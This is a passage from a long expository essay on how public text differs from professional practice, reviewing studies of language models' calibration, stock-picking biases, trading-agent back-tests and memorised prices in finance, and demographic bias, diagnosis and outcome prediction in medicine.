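An error in the ground truth pushes *k* towards 1, because the true percentage is on both sides of the equation. If a small sample happens to understate success on an item, the model's error and the reporting ratio both look too high for that item. With enough records, the tester can split them in half and calculate the ratio from one half and the model's error from the other. If a register is wrong throughout, splitting it won't help, and the tester needs a different source.

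Most home-made tests have too few items. DanRKAlex (2026), in *A Calibration Benchmark for LLM Beliefs Across a Taxonomic Hierarchy*, calls his own test of 54 questions on six models "somewhat underpowered". The invented items fit their line unusually well. Real answers might typically miss it by half a unit, the difference between 50% and 62%. With that much scatter, eight items would give *k* to within about 0.33 either way, which is too imprecise to distinguish a model that passes on a fifth of the skew from one that passes on half. Forty items with the same spread of ratios would narrow this to about 0.12. A tester who can find only a dozen should report the direction of the errors and leave out *k*, or compare only the order of the items, as the Cross-Care test of disease prevalence does with the statistic Kendall's tau. Using *k* to correct a model's answers requires a more precise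 estimate than checking whether *k* is above zero.

The developer may replace the model, sometimes without changing the name that users see. The tester should therefore record the exact version, date and settings with the results, and keep the prompts and scoring script. Repeating the test on a new model then takes an afternoon. The tester should also leave about ten items out of anything published, including posts about the results, so that later models can't learn those answers from published material.

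## Finance: published strategies, private methods and model advice

Unlike a better way to repair a hernia, a way to spot underpriced shares can become less profitable once it is published, because other people buy the same shares and the price rises sooner. In the selection model, the better a trading method works, the less likely it is to reach the corpus. American rules require large investment managers to disclose many of their shareholdings every quarter, but not their reasons for buying them.

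The methods that do reach public text include many that have stopped working, many that never worked outside the data their inventors tested them on, and many that someone is selling. Advice that doesn't depend on outwitting other investors is more reliable. Spreading money across many investments and avoiding high fees still help when millions of people do them, so nobody gains by hiding this advice.

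### What publication does to a strategy

McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, measured how fast the returns of published strategies decline. They collected 97 characteristics that 80 studies had reported as predictors of share returns, such as momentum, the tendency of recent winners to keep rising. For most characteristics, they built a portfolio that bought the fifth of shares with the best predicted returns and sold short the fifth with the worst. (Selling short means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less.) They compared three periods: the years that the original study covered, the time between the end of its data and its publication (nearly five years on average), and the years after publication, up to 2013.

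In the original years, the average portfolio, which held the favoured shares and sold short an equal value of the others, earned 0.582% a month. By the main estimate, it earned 0.432% a month in the gap between those years and publication, and 0.245% after publication. Those returns were 26% and 58% lower than in the original years. Trading costs of 0.25% a month would have wiped out the return after publication.

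Economists disagree about the cause. If the original researchers had just searched old data until they found a pattern, returns should collapse in new data even before the paper is published. McLean and Pontiff treat the 26% fall before publication as the most that such searching can explain, since traders who read drafts may have caused part of it. They attribute the further 32-point fall after publication to investors who, as McLean told Fortune (2012), "learn from the paper and begin to trade on that strategy".

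Another view is that some shares earn more because they are riskier. The economist John Cochrane has argued that publicity should not remove a reward for risk. Risk can't explain the whole pattern, because returns fell after publication. But they didn't fall to zero, and part of what remains may be that reward.

McLean and Pontiff also checked whether every strategy had faded at about the same time, as trading became cheaper and hedge funds multiplied. When they compared each strategy with the others in the same month, the fall after publication was still 53%. Trading in the affected shares increased after publication, and more of the profit survived in shares that are expensive to trade. Both results fit the idea that readers of the papers compete the profit away. However, returns were 0.43 points below their original level in the fourth year after publication and only 0.21 points below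 it in the fifth, so the averages are a poor guide to how fast any one strategy will decay.

Some strategies did not fade on this schedule. Returns to momentum rose, at least for some years, after its best-known paper appeared in 1993. Index funds that followed two other famous findings, about small companies and companies with low prices relative to their assets, earned less than the research had suggested. Wiggins (2016), summarizing McLean and Pontiff's paper for the CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, notes that companies already sell many such findings as financial products. These companies have a reason to keep quoting the original returns.

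A model that repeated those original returns as a forecast would overstate the later ones by a factor of about 2.4. As with the antidepressant trials, a capable model has the information to correct this, because McLean and Pontiff's paper is public and well known. But it cannot learn from that paper the method that a trading firm uses now.

### Textbook methods and professional ones

Practice also differs from public text even when nobody is keeping methods secret. Finance courses teach students to value a company by *discounted cash flow*. The students forecast the cash the company will produce and convert each future sum into its value today, using a yearly discount rate that reflects the risk. They add up these values and subtract the price to get the net present value, and are taught to buy if it is positive.

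Gompers, Kaplan and Mukharlyamov surveyed 79 private equity investors for *What Do Private Equity Firms Say They Do?* (2015). Private equity investors buy whole companies, usually with a lot of borrowed money, and those in the survey managed more than $750 billion in total. Few used discounted cash flow to evaluate investments. They relied on the internal rate of return (the yearly rate at which the invested money grows) and the multiple of invested capital (the money they get back divided by the money they put in). They typically aimed for an internal rate of return of 25%.

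The choice of method can reverse the decision. Suppose an investor can buy a company for $100 million and expects to sell it for $250 million in five years, with no payments in between. The multiple is 2.5 and the internal rate of return is about 20%. At a discount rate of 12%, the sale is worth about $142 million today, so an investor using the textbook method would buy. An investor with a 25% target would refuse, because the company would have to sell for about $305 million to meet it.

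The high target is not necessarily a mistake, since it may allow for overly optimistic forecasts, although the investors also correct those directly. Buyouts' *Buyout firms target 27 percent gross IRR on deals*, a trade-press account of the survey that gives a slightly higher target, reports that respondents cut company managers' profit forecasts by 20% on average. They looked deeply into fewer than 24 of every 100 opportunities and completed six. A student could work through many textbook valuations without learning to cut forecasts or screen out most opportunities.

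Respondents might have had reasons to flatter themselves, but Chief Investment Officer's *What Private Equity Sells vs. What They Actually Do* reports that the survey was anonymous and that Gompers and his co-authors saw no strong sign that investors had skewed their answers.

Finance chiefs follow the textbook more closely than private equity investors do, so it would be wrong to infer from private equity that finance professionals in general ignore net present value. In a 2001 survey of 392 finance chiefs by John Graham and Campbell Harvey, about three quarters said they always or almost always used net present value to appraise projects, and about as many used the internal rate of return. More than half also used the payback period, the time a project takes to return its cost. Textbooks criticise this measure because it ignores everything the project earns afterwards.

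Both surveys would be good sources of questions for a test of pass-through, although a model might just recall the published percentages. It would also help to give the model an ordinary deal and note which method it uses when none is suggested.

### Which shares models favour

Lee, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *Your AI, Not Your View*, tested whether models lean towards buying or selling particular companies' shares. They used 427 companies that had been in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, for five years. A separate model invented equal numbers of arguments for buying and selling each share, all with a forecast of a 5% move. Six models then had to choose "buy" or "sell" ten times per share, with the arguments in a different order each time. The score was the difference between the numbers of "buy" and "sell" answers, divided by ten. A model that answered at random would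 score about 0.25 on average, and one that always gave the same answer would score 1.

DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.86 on the largest quarter of the companies and 0.67 on the smallest. Four of the six models had a statistically significant gap between size groups, while GPT-4.1 scored between 0.40 and 0.43 in every size group. The effect of sector also differed by model. Llama 4 Scout was most one-sided about energy companies, and DeepSeek-V3 about technology companies.

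Lee and colleagues' score does not distinguish buying from selling, so a model that always sold Apple would score as high as one that always bought it. They describe the result as a preference for large companies, but it is safer to conclude that the models made more consistent choices about those companies. They suggest that the models were trained on more text about large companies, which could make choices more consistent whether or not the text was favourable. *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation* (Zhi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence of favouritism. It found that seven models consistently favoured particular investments in their recommendations, such as Apple shares.

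In another test, Lee's team presented models with arguments for buying recent winners and arguments for buying recent losers. Most models favoured the losers, four of them significantly. Academic finance has documented momentum, the tendency of recent winners to keep outperforming, for decades, so these models weren't simply repeating published research. Their preference may come from popular advice to buy low and sell high, but the experiment could not show where it came from.

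The models nearly always switched their choice when all the arguments opposed their leaning, but they switched much less often when the prompt also contained some supporting arguments, even though the opposing ones were more numerous. In the test of winners and losers, most models switched less than 60% of the time even when the forecast move was 15% in the opposing arguments and 5% in the supporting ones. This is an artificial test because the arguments were invented and the models were forced to choose, and Lee and colleagues warn that a newer reasoning model might simply compare the numbers.

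An expert's verdict may influence a model more than an argument does. In *Fin-Bias*, Hu and Zhao (2026) gave models long reports by analysts and found that the models' decisions moved towards the analyst's rating when the report included one. Stock analysts issue far more "buy" ratings than "sell" ratings, so a model that reads their reports before answering may pick up that slant, whatever it learnt in training.

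### Twenty years of back-tests

A *back-test* runs a strategy on past prices to see what it would have earned. Li, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, found that published back-tests of model-run strategies were mostly short and narrow. One covered three shares for three months. Such tests often use companies that are famous today, which means picking past winners.

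Researchers reran two published systems, FinMem and FinAgent, with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. FinMem's developers had reported a gain of 62% on Tesla shares between October 2022 and April 2023. With ordinary commissions included, the rerun gained 20% with GPT-4o-mini and 5% with GPT-4o. Tesla shares lost 20% over the period, so both versions still beat holding the stock, but holding Netflix or Microsoft shares earned more than trading them.

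The longer test ran from 2004 to 2024. For each period, Li and colleagues chose companies from the S&P 500 as it stood then, including those that later failed or left the market. The table gives the average yearly return per share and the Sharpe ratio, which is the return above that of a safe investment divided by how much returns fluctuate.

| | Random shares: return (%) | Random shares: Sharpe ratio | Recent winners: return (%) | Recent winners: Sharpe ratio |
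|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy and hold | 6.7 | 0.32 | 9.9 | 0.38 |
| FinAgent | 4.5 | 0.09 | 14.0 | 0.10 |
| FinMem | −0.1 | −0.25 | 3.6 | 0.03 |

FinAgent's returns were erratic, as its low Sharpe ratio shows, so the 14% is less impressive than it looks. Li and colleagues also estimated *alpha*, the return left after subtracting what the strategy earned from market exposure. FinAgent's alpha on recent winners was 6.6%, with a *p*-value of 0.35, so chance could easily have produced it. Neither system had a significant alpha in any reported setting.

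Both systems were too cautious when the market rose strongly and took too much risk when it fell. The evidence that they took too much risk in falling markets is thin, because the team counted only years with a loss of at least 20% as falling markets, and 2008 is the only clear case. FinMem also traded far too much, and its commissions were five to nine times as high as FinAgent's.

### Remembered prices

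GPT-4o's training data probably covered much of the period in Li's test, which should have helped it. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, measured how much the model had memorized. Given only a date between 1990 and September 2023, it recalled the closing level of the S&P 500 with an average error of 0.61%. For dates after its training data ended, the average error was 16.87%. It also recalled the monthly American unemployment rate with an average error of 0.03 percentage points.

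Instructions to forget did not work. The team told GPT-4o to use no information from after 2010 and asked whether economic growth in each quarter would exceed 2.5%. It was right for 97.6% of quarters before 2010 and 98.0% of those after. For quarters after its training, it was right 40% of the time, although only six could be tested. Hiding names did not reliably work either. The model identified the furniture maker Ethan Allen and the correct quarter from a transcript of a call with investors that had names, places, dates and numbers removed.

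A good forecast about a period in the training data is therefore almost no evidence of skill. *A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2026) gives the example of Kodak, which obtained a loan in July 2020 to make ingredients for Covid-19 drugs. A model rated the news as good for the shares with complete confidence, and the shares had risen 318% the next day. The rating may have come from reasoning that a loan helps a struggling company, or from headlines in the training data. The same doubt applies to any adviser's software with an excellent record on past data.

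### Trading in 2026

Live trading avoids the problem because future prices have not yet been published. In a contest that began on 19 November 2025, several agents (models that act on their own) traded American shares and funds every hour, each starting with $10,000 of simulated money. *Evaluating Investment Logic in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the contest and concludes that leading models are outstanding at finding information but often miss critical events or analyse them badly in live conditions. Agents also trade real money for thousands of users, and *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) documents six months of such trading.

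Each live trading day happens only once, however, and a short record mostly reflects luck. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, instead replayed three periods many times. Six models made 91 runs, trading shares in 56 large American companies and starting with $100,000. The models ranged from Meta's small Llama 3.2 3B to mid-size commercial models such as GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Every fifth trading day, each agent saw prices, indicators and the headlines published before the market closed. Its orders went through at the next morning's prices, at a cost of at least 0.05% of each trade. The table shows total returns, in per cent, for runs with company names and dates hidden. The 2026 period runs from 2 January to 11 November.

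| | 2026 | 2022 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 fund | +12.1 | −18.6 | +17.2 |
| All 56 companies equally | +11.4 | −12.4 | +40.1 |
| Trend-following rule | +19.0 | −5.9 | +67.4 |
| Best model's average | +8.1 | +1.4 | +25.4 |
| Worst model's average | −0.6 | −8.4 | +0.9 |

The 2020 figures for the 56 companies and the trend rule look so good partly because Wang chose the companies from today's largest, which had prospered. The agents had the same advantage, but most still trailed the index fund that year.

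No run had a significant alpha. On its own this is weak evidence, because a single year is so noisy that an alpha would need to be around 14% to be significant. The average alpha over all runs is more informative, at −2.3% a year with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%. Wang also replaced the share in each trade with a random one from the same sector on the same day. On average, the agents' real choices ranked at the 54th percentile of these random ones, compared with the 50th expected from no skill.

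Two runs of the same model that differed only in their random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. In 2026 the gap between the best and worst models was 8.7 points. A customer who compared two trading products by one year's returns would learn very little about which was better.

Memory of the period did not help the agents. GPT-5.6 Luna could recall quite well which shares had done better in 2022, but showing it the real names did not improve its forecasts. Wang did not test the most capable models of 2026, which might do better.

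### Why the agents did no better

Such results have three possible explanations: the useful knowledge is private, the models learned the wrong lessons from public text, or the market is hard for everyone. Only the first two are reasons to think a model knows less than a professional.

The difficulty of predicting the market explains much of the agents' results. In Wang's 2026 data, any effect a headline still had on the price an hour after it appeared was too small to measure. No indicator or news score in the agents' prompts reliably predicted the next week's returns, so an expert who saw only the same material would have had little basis for a prediction. Most professional fund managers also earn less than a cheap index fund over long periods, after fees.

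But matching the index is easy, and the agents usually failed to do that when it rose, because they held too much cash. In 2020 they had 69% of their money in shares at the market's peak in February, 14% at its low in March, and only 42% at the end of June, after most of the recovery. This error has nothing to do with secret methods. The models may have learnt excessive caution from frightening news or from post-training, though Wang didn't trace the cause. The prompt also didn't tell them to beat the index, and the same caution protected them in 2022.

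The agents' use of news looks more like something learned from public text. All five models that traded regularly were more likely to buy shares with good news, although good news had almost no relation to the following week's returns. The habit cost them little. When Wang removed the headlines, two of the models earned about as much as before, with an average difference of −0.3 percentage points (interval −3.4 to +2.7).

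The trend-following rule was one of five that Wang tried, and the other four returned between −6.5% and +4.9% in 2026. Nobody could have known in January which of the five to choose, so the rule's success doesn't show that the models ignored good public advice.

Neither study can show how much private knowledge would have helped, because the agents received only public data. Li and colleagues left out private news feeds and expert analyses so that others could repeat their work, and Wang's agents had no private signals. The missing experiment is to run the same model on the same days with and without a trading firm's private signals. A firm that tried this and made money would have little reason to publish the result.

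### Work that needs no secret

Much of finance does not involve beating other investors. A company's reported debt is the same number however many people have read the accounts, so a model can usefully extract it without having an edge over anyone. Lopez-Lira and colleagues consider simple extraction of names and figures mostly safe from the memory problem, unlike tasks that call for judgement. For example, a model that knows about the 2008 crash may rate a 2007 article about housing as more negative than it seemed at the time. Hindsight cannot distort the reading of a report published this morning, but its writers still chose what to emphasise. Asking a model for the figures and the page they came from is safer than asking for an opinion of the company's prospects.

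Models are also fairly dependable at carrying out a plan. Wang added one rule to GPT-5.6 Luna's prompt, to keep at least 30% in cash when markets looked uncertain or risky. The share of money in stocks fell in all six comparisons, by an average of 30 percentage points, and the largest loss from a peak shrank by 9 points. Over 4,394 decisions in the main study, the models failed to give a usable reply only four times, all with the smallest model. No rule made the models better at choosing stocks, so the account's owner has to supply a sound plan. The owner can then check the account to see whether the model is following it.

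## Medicine: published cases, hospital records and model advice

Doctors gain by publishing treatments that work, so public text covers the best methods in medicine far better than those in finance. But it covers ordinary patients poorly, because the law protects their records and few journals would publish them even if it didn't.

Public medical text includes trials, guidelines, textbook vignettes and case reports, all of which differ from what happens on a ward. Journals favour trials with positive results, as they did for antidepressants. Guidelines describe what doctors should do, which may not be what they do. Vignettes, which are short cases written for teaching, feature typical patients so that students will recognise the disease. Case reports describe unusual patients. An ordinary case of pneumonia produces admission notes, test results, a discharge letter and an insurance claim,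 but no published article.

A single hospital group can hold a huge amount of this unpublished text. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*, used 180 million notes about 11.7 million patients of NYU Langone Health in New York. The notes date from 2003 to 2023 and contain about 60 billion words. Privacy concerns have limited most other clinical language models to learning from PubMed, an index of research papers, and MIMIC, a set of records from one Boston hospital.

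### Who gets which disease

Public text can give a distorted picture of which people fall ill. In *Cross-Care*, Chen, Gallifant and colleagues (2024) counted how often the names of 89 diseases appeared near words for six racial or ethnic groups and three genders in the Pile, an 825-gigabyte collection of English text for training models. White people had the most mentions for 87 of the diseases, and Indigenous people had the second fewest for 86. Official US figures on how common a disease is in each group were readily available for only 15 of the diseases, and Indigenous people often had the highest rate in those figures.

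The team then tested what models had learnt. They wrote ten templates for sentences such as "[disease] patients are usually [group] in America", and ranked the groups by how probable a model found each version. They compared these rankings with the official ones using *Kendall's tau*, which takes every pair of items and checks whether two rankings put them in the same order:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs.

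For example, diagnosed diabetes in the US is most common among Black adults, then Hispanic adults, then White adults. Suppose a model ranks them Black, White, Hispanic. It orders two of the three pairs correctly and reverses White and Hispanic, so tau is (2 − 1) / 3, or 0.33. Identical rankings give 1, opposite rankings give −1, and random guesses average 0.

Among openly available models, the highest tau for race or gender was 0.33 and the median was −0.05, so a typical model put slightly fewer than half of the pairs in the right order. The models included versions of Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen 1.5, some with about 70 billion parameters. Neither further training on medical text nor post-training fixed the rankings.

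The Pile does not seem to fully explain the models' errors, because their rankings often failed to match the Pile too. The team tested two families of models, Pythia and Mamba, that were trained only on the Pile. Their rankings were usually closer to the Pile's than to the official ones, especially for gender, but they generally disagreed with the Pile about which racial group came first. They also put Hispanic people second from last for almost all 89 diseases, which looks more like a general preference for certain words than a link to particular diseases. The Llama and Mistral models leaned towards women when prompted in Chinese and towards men when prompted in French.

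The test also has flaws. A program that counts "white" near a disease will count white blood cells. The official figures are rates within each group, whereas the number of mentions also depends on the group's size. White people are the largest group in the US, so text that mentioned every patient once would still mention them most often for many diseases. The template about who patients "usually" are has the same problem, because the correct answer is the group with the most patients, and a model could give that answer and still score badly. *Cross-Care* is therefore good evidence that these models' sentence probabilities are a poor guide to disease rates, but weak evidence that the models learned a skew from their training text. The team couldn't test closed models such as GPT-4 because their developers don't reveal the necessary probabilities.

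Researchers can still ask a closed model to describe a patient. Zack, Lehman and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases*, had GPT-4 write 1,000 patient vignettes for each of 18 conditions and compared the patients' demographics with US statistics. For sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease more common in Black people and in women, the patient was Black 97% of the time and a Black woman 81% of the time, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2024). The stereotypes also affected GPT-4's advice. When the researchers changed only the patient's race or gender in a teaching case, GPT-4's list of possible diagnoses and its recommendations for expensive procedures changed.

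A direct retest found no improvement over GPT-4 in two newer models. In *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, Docking, Li and colleagues (2026) used the original study's conditions and method to generate 36,000 vignettes with OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which reason before they answer. The table compares the results of the two studies.

| | GPT-4 | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
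|---|---|---|---|
| Median excess of Black patients (percentage points) | 15 | 44 | 31 |
| Conditions with a racial group off by more than 20 points | 12 of 18 | 14 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
| Conditions with gender off by more than 20 points | 12 of 18 | 10 of 18 | 12 of 18 |

The most likely explanation is that the models wrote about a typical patient every time, as the author of a textbook vignette would. If 60% of patients with some disease are women, a model that always picks the more common gender will produce 100% women, even if the proportion in its training text was correct. Docking and colleagues found some support for this in a sample of 20 vignettes, where DeepSeek-R1's reasoning often contained the remark that a disease was "more prevalent in" some group, but without figures. *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* (2026) describes an extreme case. Women outnumber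 men by only about 1.5 or 2 to 1 in common psychiatric disorders such as depression, but the models made nearly all psychiatric patients female.

An error of this kind matters most to someone who generates many cases, such as to train students or simulate a clinic. *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (2026) collected 28,800 simulated mental-health responses from four models and found that they did not resemble the epidemiology of any real population. It is safer to give the model the proportions and have it write patients to fit them, because asking the model for the proportions may not be enough. In *Early Risk Prediction with Temporally and Contextually Grounded Clinical Language Processing* (2025), a model falsely wrote that diabetes was more common in White Americans than in other groups, and attributed this to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Elsewhere it wrote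 that diabetes was more common in Black and Hispanic Americans.

### Diagnosing real patients

A model can be wrong about patients in general and still diagnose individual patients well. The best evidence comes from Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*. They chose 76 patients at random from the emergency department of a Boston hospital and gave their records to two experienced doctors and to o1, an OpenAI model from 2024. The model and the doctors each listed possible diagnoses at three stages, using only what staff had known by then. Two other doctors graded the lists and could almost never tell which were the model's. The table shows the percentage of lists that contained the right diagnosis or one very close to it.

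| | On arrival | After seeing the emergency doctor | On admission to a ward |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 67.1 | 72.4 | 81.6 |
| First doctor | 55.3 | 61.8 | 78.9 |
| Second doctor | 50.0 | 52.6 | 69.7 |

The model's advantage was largest when patients arrived, when the least information was available. With 76 patients, each percentage is uncertain by about ten points either way, and two doctors are a small sample. The result is still hard to dismiss, because nobody had selected the patients for being interesting or edited their notes for a textbook. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) quotes one of the researchers, Adam Rodman, as saying that the model "works with the messy real-world data of the emergency department".

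This success makes sense given what doctors publish. Textbooks and papers describe the symptoms of thousands of diseases, and a model can retain far more of them than any doctor can. The records also supplied much of the knowledge that public text lacks, because a nurse had already decided what was worth writing down and a doctor had chosen which tests to order. The model and both doctors scored higher as staff added more of this information.

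Brodeur and colleagues also checked whether an earlier version of the model, o1-preview, had memorised published cases. They gave it 143 diagnostic puzzles from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Its list of possible diagnoses included the right one in 79.8% of the cases published before its training data ended and 73.5% of the later ones. The difference was not statistically significant, but the later group works out at only 34 cases, so the test could have missed a modest effect of memorisation. A separate test used six cases that had never been public, to rule out memorisation. The model's median score was 97%, compared with 74% for doctors using their normal reference sources, a difference that just missed statistical significance.

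The model had a larger lead on treatment. On five vignettes about what to do next, it scored a median of 89%, compared with 34% for doctors with normal resources and 41% for doctors who could also consult GPT-4. Twenty-five experts helped develop the cases and the scoring. Five cases are too few to represent medical practice, but the result is some evidence that a model can learn from public text how to manage diseases, not just diagnose them.

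Microsoft's MAI-DxO, a newer system, imitates a panel of experts who work through a case step by step. In a larger simulation, it diagnosed 83% of complex cases correctly, according to WFMD's *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026). Revell's *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (2026) puts this at more than twice the accuracy of general physicians. The peer-reviewed study also found that MAI-DxO chose tests with a lower estimated cost, according to International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026). However, general physicians do not spend most of their day on complex cases, and a test made up of such cases can't show how often a system would order needless scans for someone with a passing virus.

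In a September 2026 paper in the journal *JAMA*, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and the investor Vinod Khosla reviewed hundreds of studies and argued that AI alone would probably provide better care than doctors working with or without AI, for tasks that consist mainly of thinking. In a Chinese news report on the paper, 凤凰网's *《美国医学会杂志》一论文称AI已超越人类医生，引发行业反对* (2026), John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, objected that some of the studies were only simulations and that others contradicted the argument. He also cited research in which most patients had trouble getting the expert advice they needed from a chatbot.

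Whyte's point about patients applies to the emergency study, where the model depended on notes by trained staff. The comparison covered only text, so it left out a patient's colour, breathing and signs of distress. Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, pointed out that the task was to give a second opinion, not to make decisions in real time. Brodeur and colleagues call the emergency test a proof of concept, because decisions in that department are often about who needs treatment first and where to send each patient. They also found that, on another set of teaching cases, o1-preview was not significantly better than doctors at listing the dangerous diagnoses that nobody should miss.

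Brodeur and Rodman also helped lead a report on the state of clinical AI. Stanford Medicine's *Clinical AI has boomed* (2026) summarises the report's warning that many claims of "superhuman" performance come from narrow tests that leave out the uncertainty and complicated workflow of everyday care. Brodeur and Rodman's emergency study avoids part of that problem, and current models are much newer than o1. It is reasonable to take a current model's list of possible diagnoses seriously if someone competent has examined the patient and written down what they found.

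### Rare diseases

Medical students learn to consider common diseases before rare ones, but public text overrepresents rare diseases. A disease that affects one person in a million may have dozens of case reports, while millions of people have colds that nobody writes about. A model that estimated disease frequency from this text would suspect rare diseases too often in ordinary patients.

The few direct measurements are mildly reassuring. Brodeur and colleagues gave o1-preview five cases from primary care, asked how likely a disease was before and after a test result, and compared its answers with those of 553 doctors, nurses and other practitioners. Overall, o1-preview did about as well as GPT-4, and the practitioners' estimates varied far more than either model's. On a case of possible heart disease, o1-preview was much closer than the practitioners to the reference figure for the risk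 after a test. But an expert panel had based the reference figures on published estimates, so the comparison could not detect a model's error if the same error appeared in the medical literature. The five cases also involved common problems, so they provide little evidence of how often a model would suggest a rare disease to a healthy person.

Case reports might at least help when a patient does have a rare disease. Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *One Score, Two Decisions* on 2,000 real patients from a collection compiled mostly from published case reports. Each model received a list of the patient's findings, such as seizures or short stature, and named up to five possible diseases. The table shows how often each model's first choice was correct for ultra-rare diseases, which affect fewer than one person in 100,000.

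| | Correct first choice (%) |
|---|---|
| Best of eight small open models | 4.6 |
| Best of five medical models | 7.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro with reasoning | 22.4 |
| Program that matches findings to disease profiles | 25.6 |

For less rare diseases, the small models were right about 40% of the time. Some of the gap between these and the rarer diseases comes from a few diseases with many patients. When the team weighted every disease equally, the small models were still two to six times as accurate on the less rare diseases. Scale clearly helps, since DeepSeek-V4-Pro was about four times as accurate as the best small model and not significantly worse than the matching program, which compares the patient's findings with curated profiles of 8,553 diseases without a language model.

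A shortage of text may explain the low scores, and Kandpal and colleagues' work on trivia questions supports this explanation. When Jiang, Fu and colleagues compared rare and less rare diseases with similar numbers of mentions in text, most of the gap remained, but they had too few matched pairs to rule the explanation out. A model may also learn little about a disease from a single case report, because the report describes one patient, and the next patient may share only half of the symptoms. The curated profiles combine information from many patients, which probably explains part of their advantage.

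The small models were also badly overconfident about ultra-rare diseases. A doctor should therefore check a model's rare diagnosis against a curated database or a genetic test, however confident the answer sounds. The suggestion can still be valuable, because checking for one disease is much easier than thinking of it among thousands.

### What happens to the patient next

Hospitals also need forecasts that textbooks do not contain. Jiang, Chen and colleagues built a test of how well models make such forecasts, called ReMedE, from 668,331 notes. The model reads a note from a patient's admission or discharge and predicts one of five things: whether the patient will return within 30 days, whether they will die in hospital, how long they will stay, whether the insurer will refuse the claim, or how they score on a standard index of chronic illness.

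The measure is *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that the model gave a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who returned than to a randomly chosen patient who did not. Random guessing scores 50%, a perfect model scores 100%, and a model that tends to rank patients backwards scores below 50%. For questions with more than two answers, the team scored each answer against all the others.

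Both general models, such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, and medical models scored between 36.6% and 71.7% on four of the tasks. Only predicting deaths was much easier, with a best score of 94.2%, probably because an admission note makes it fairly clear when someone is gravely ill. The 2026 revision of *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* reports the same pattern.

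The team also trained a family of models called Lang1 from scratch on 80 billion tokens of NYU Langone's records and 627 billion from the internet. They then *fine-tuned* the models by training them further on notes labelled with what had happened to the patient. The table compares the one-billion-parameter Lang1 model with a general model of similar size, Meta's Llama 3.2 1B. Each fine-tuned score comes from a model fine-tuned on that task alone. All figures are AUROC in per cent.

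| | Lang1 before | Lang1 after fine-tuning | Llama before | Llama after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return within 30 days | 48 | 77 | 56 | 72 |
| Death in hospital | 56 | 96 | 62 | 95 |
| Length of stay | 55 | 77 | 49 | 73 |
| Chronic illness index | 54 | 90 | 52 | 88 |
| Refused insurance claim | 43 | 87 | 38 | 85 |

Before fine-tuning, Lang1's scores stayed near or below chance, although pretraining on billions of words by the hospital's own staff improved its reading comprehension. Missing text was therefore only part of the problem, because the models also lacked outcomes matched to notes. A doctor finishes an admission note before anyone knows how long the patient will stay, and the insurer's decision is recorded in a billing system. A model that learns only to predict the next word of the note gets little training in connecting the note to either outcome.

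Most of the improvement came from fine-tuning on labelled examples. After fine-tuning, Llama came within one to five points of Lang1 on every task, without any pretraining on the hospital's notes. In the team's main comparison, which includes a much larger fine-tuned model, Lang1 led by 3.6 to 6.8 points. Pretraining on hospital text helped more when there were few labelled examples. Fine-tuned Lang1 also beat the best model without fine-tuning on every task, by 1.7 points for deaths and 23.7 for refused claims.

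Some of the improvement may have come from learning how to answer this sort of question. When the team fine-tuned Lang1 only on whether patients returned, its score for predicting deaths rose from 56% to 84%, without any labels for deaths. It must already have learned something relevant, much as PaLM had learned the colours of objects but needed examples to produce them. Fine-tuning on any of the medical tasks, however, left the score for predicting refused insurance claims at 61% or less, and only fine-tuning on insurers' actual decisions raised it to 87%. Medical knowledge is not much use for predicting what an insurer will pay for, so patients and hospitals should trust a model's forecast of this much less than its list of possible diagnoses, unless the model has been given the insurer's past decisions.

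These tests may understate what current models can do. None of the general models is newer than early 2025, and the team had to estimate GPT-4o's probabilities by asking each question ten times. The tests also did not compare the models with doctors, and some of the outcomes may be close to unpredictable. Even with about 360,000 labelled notes, Lang1 reached only 77% when predicting whether patients would return. The records are also incomplete. A patient who goes to a different hospital group the following week is presumably counted as not having returned.

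Some of what Lang1 learnt also applied at another hospital. When the team fine-tuned it on NYU Langone's returning patients and tested it on the Boston records in MIMIC, it scored 66.4%, almost the same as the 67.7% it scored after fine-tuning on the Boston records. Training the billion-parameter model cost about $180,000, which a large hospital group can afford.

Specialised models are not always better than general ones in medicine. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) found that small models trained on clinical text easily beat general models that were only given examples in the prompt. More recently, a study in *Nature Medicine* found that general models such as Claude and Gemini did better than dedicated medical tools, according to The Jerusalem Post's *A surprise in the AI world*. A "medical" label on a product therefore means little, and it is more useful to ask the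 seller whether the model learnt from the outcomes it is supposed to predict.

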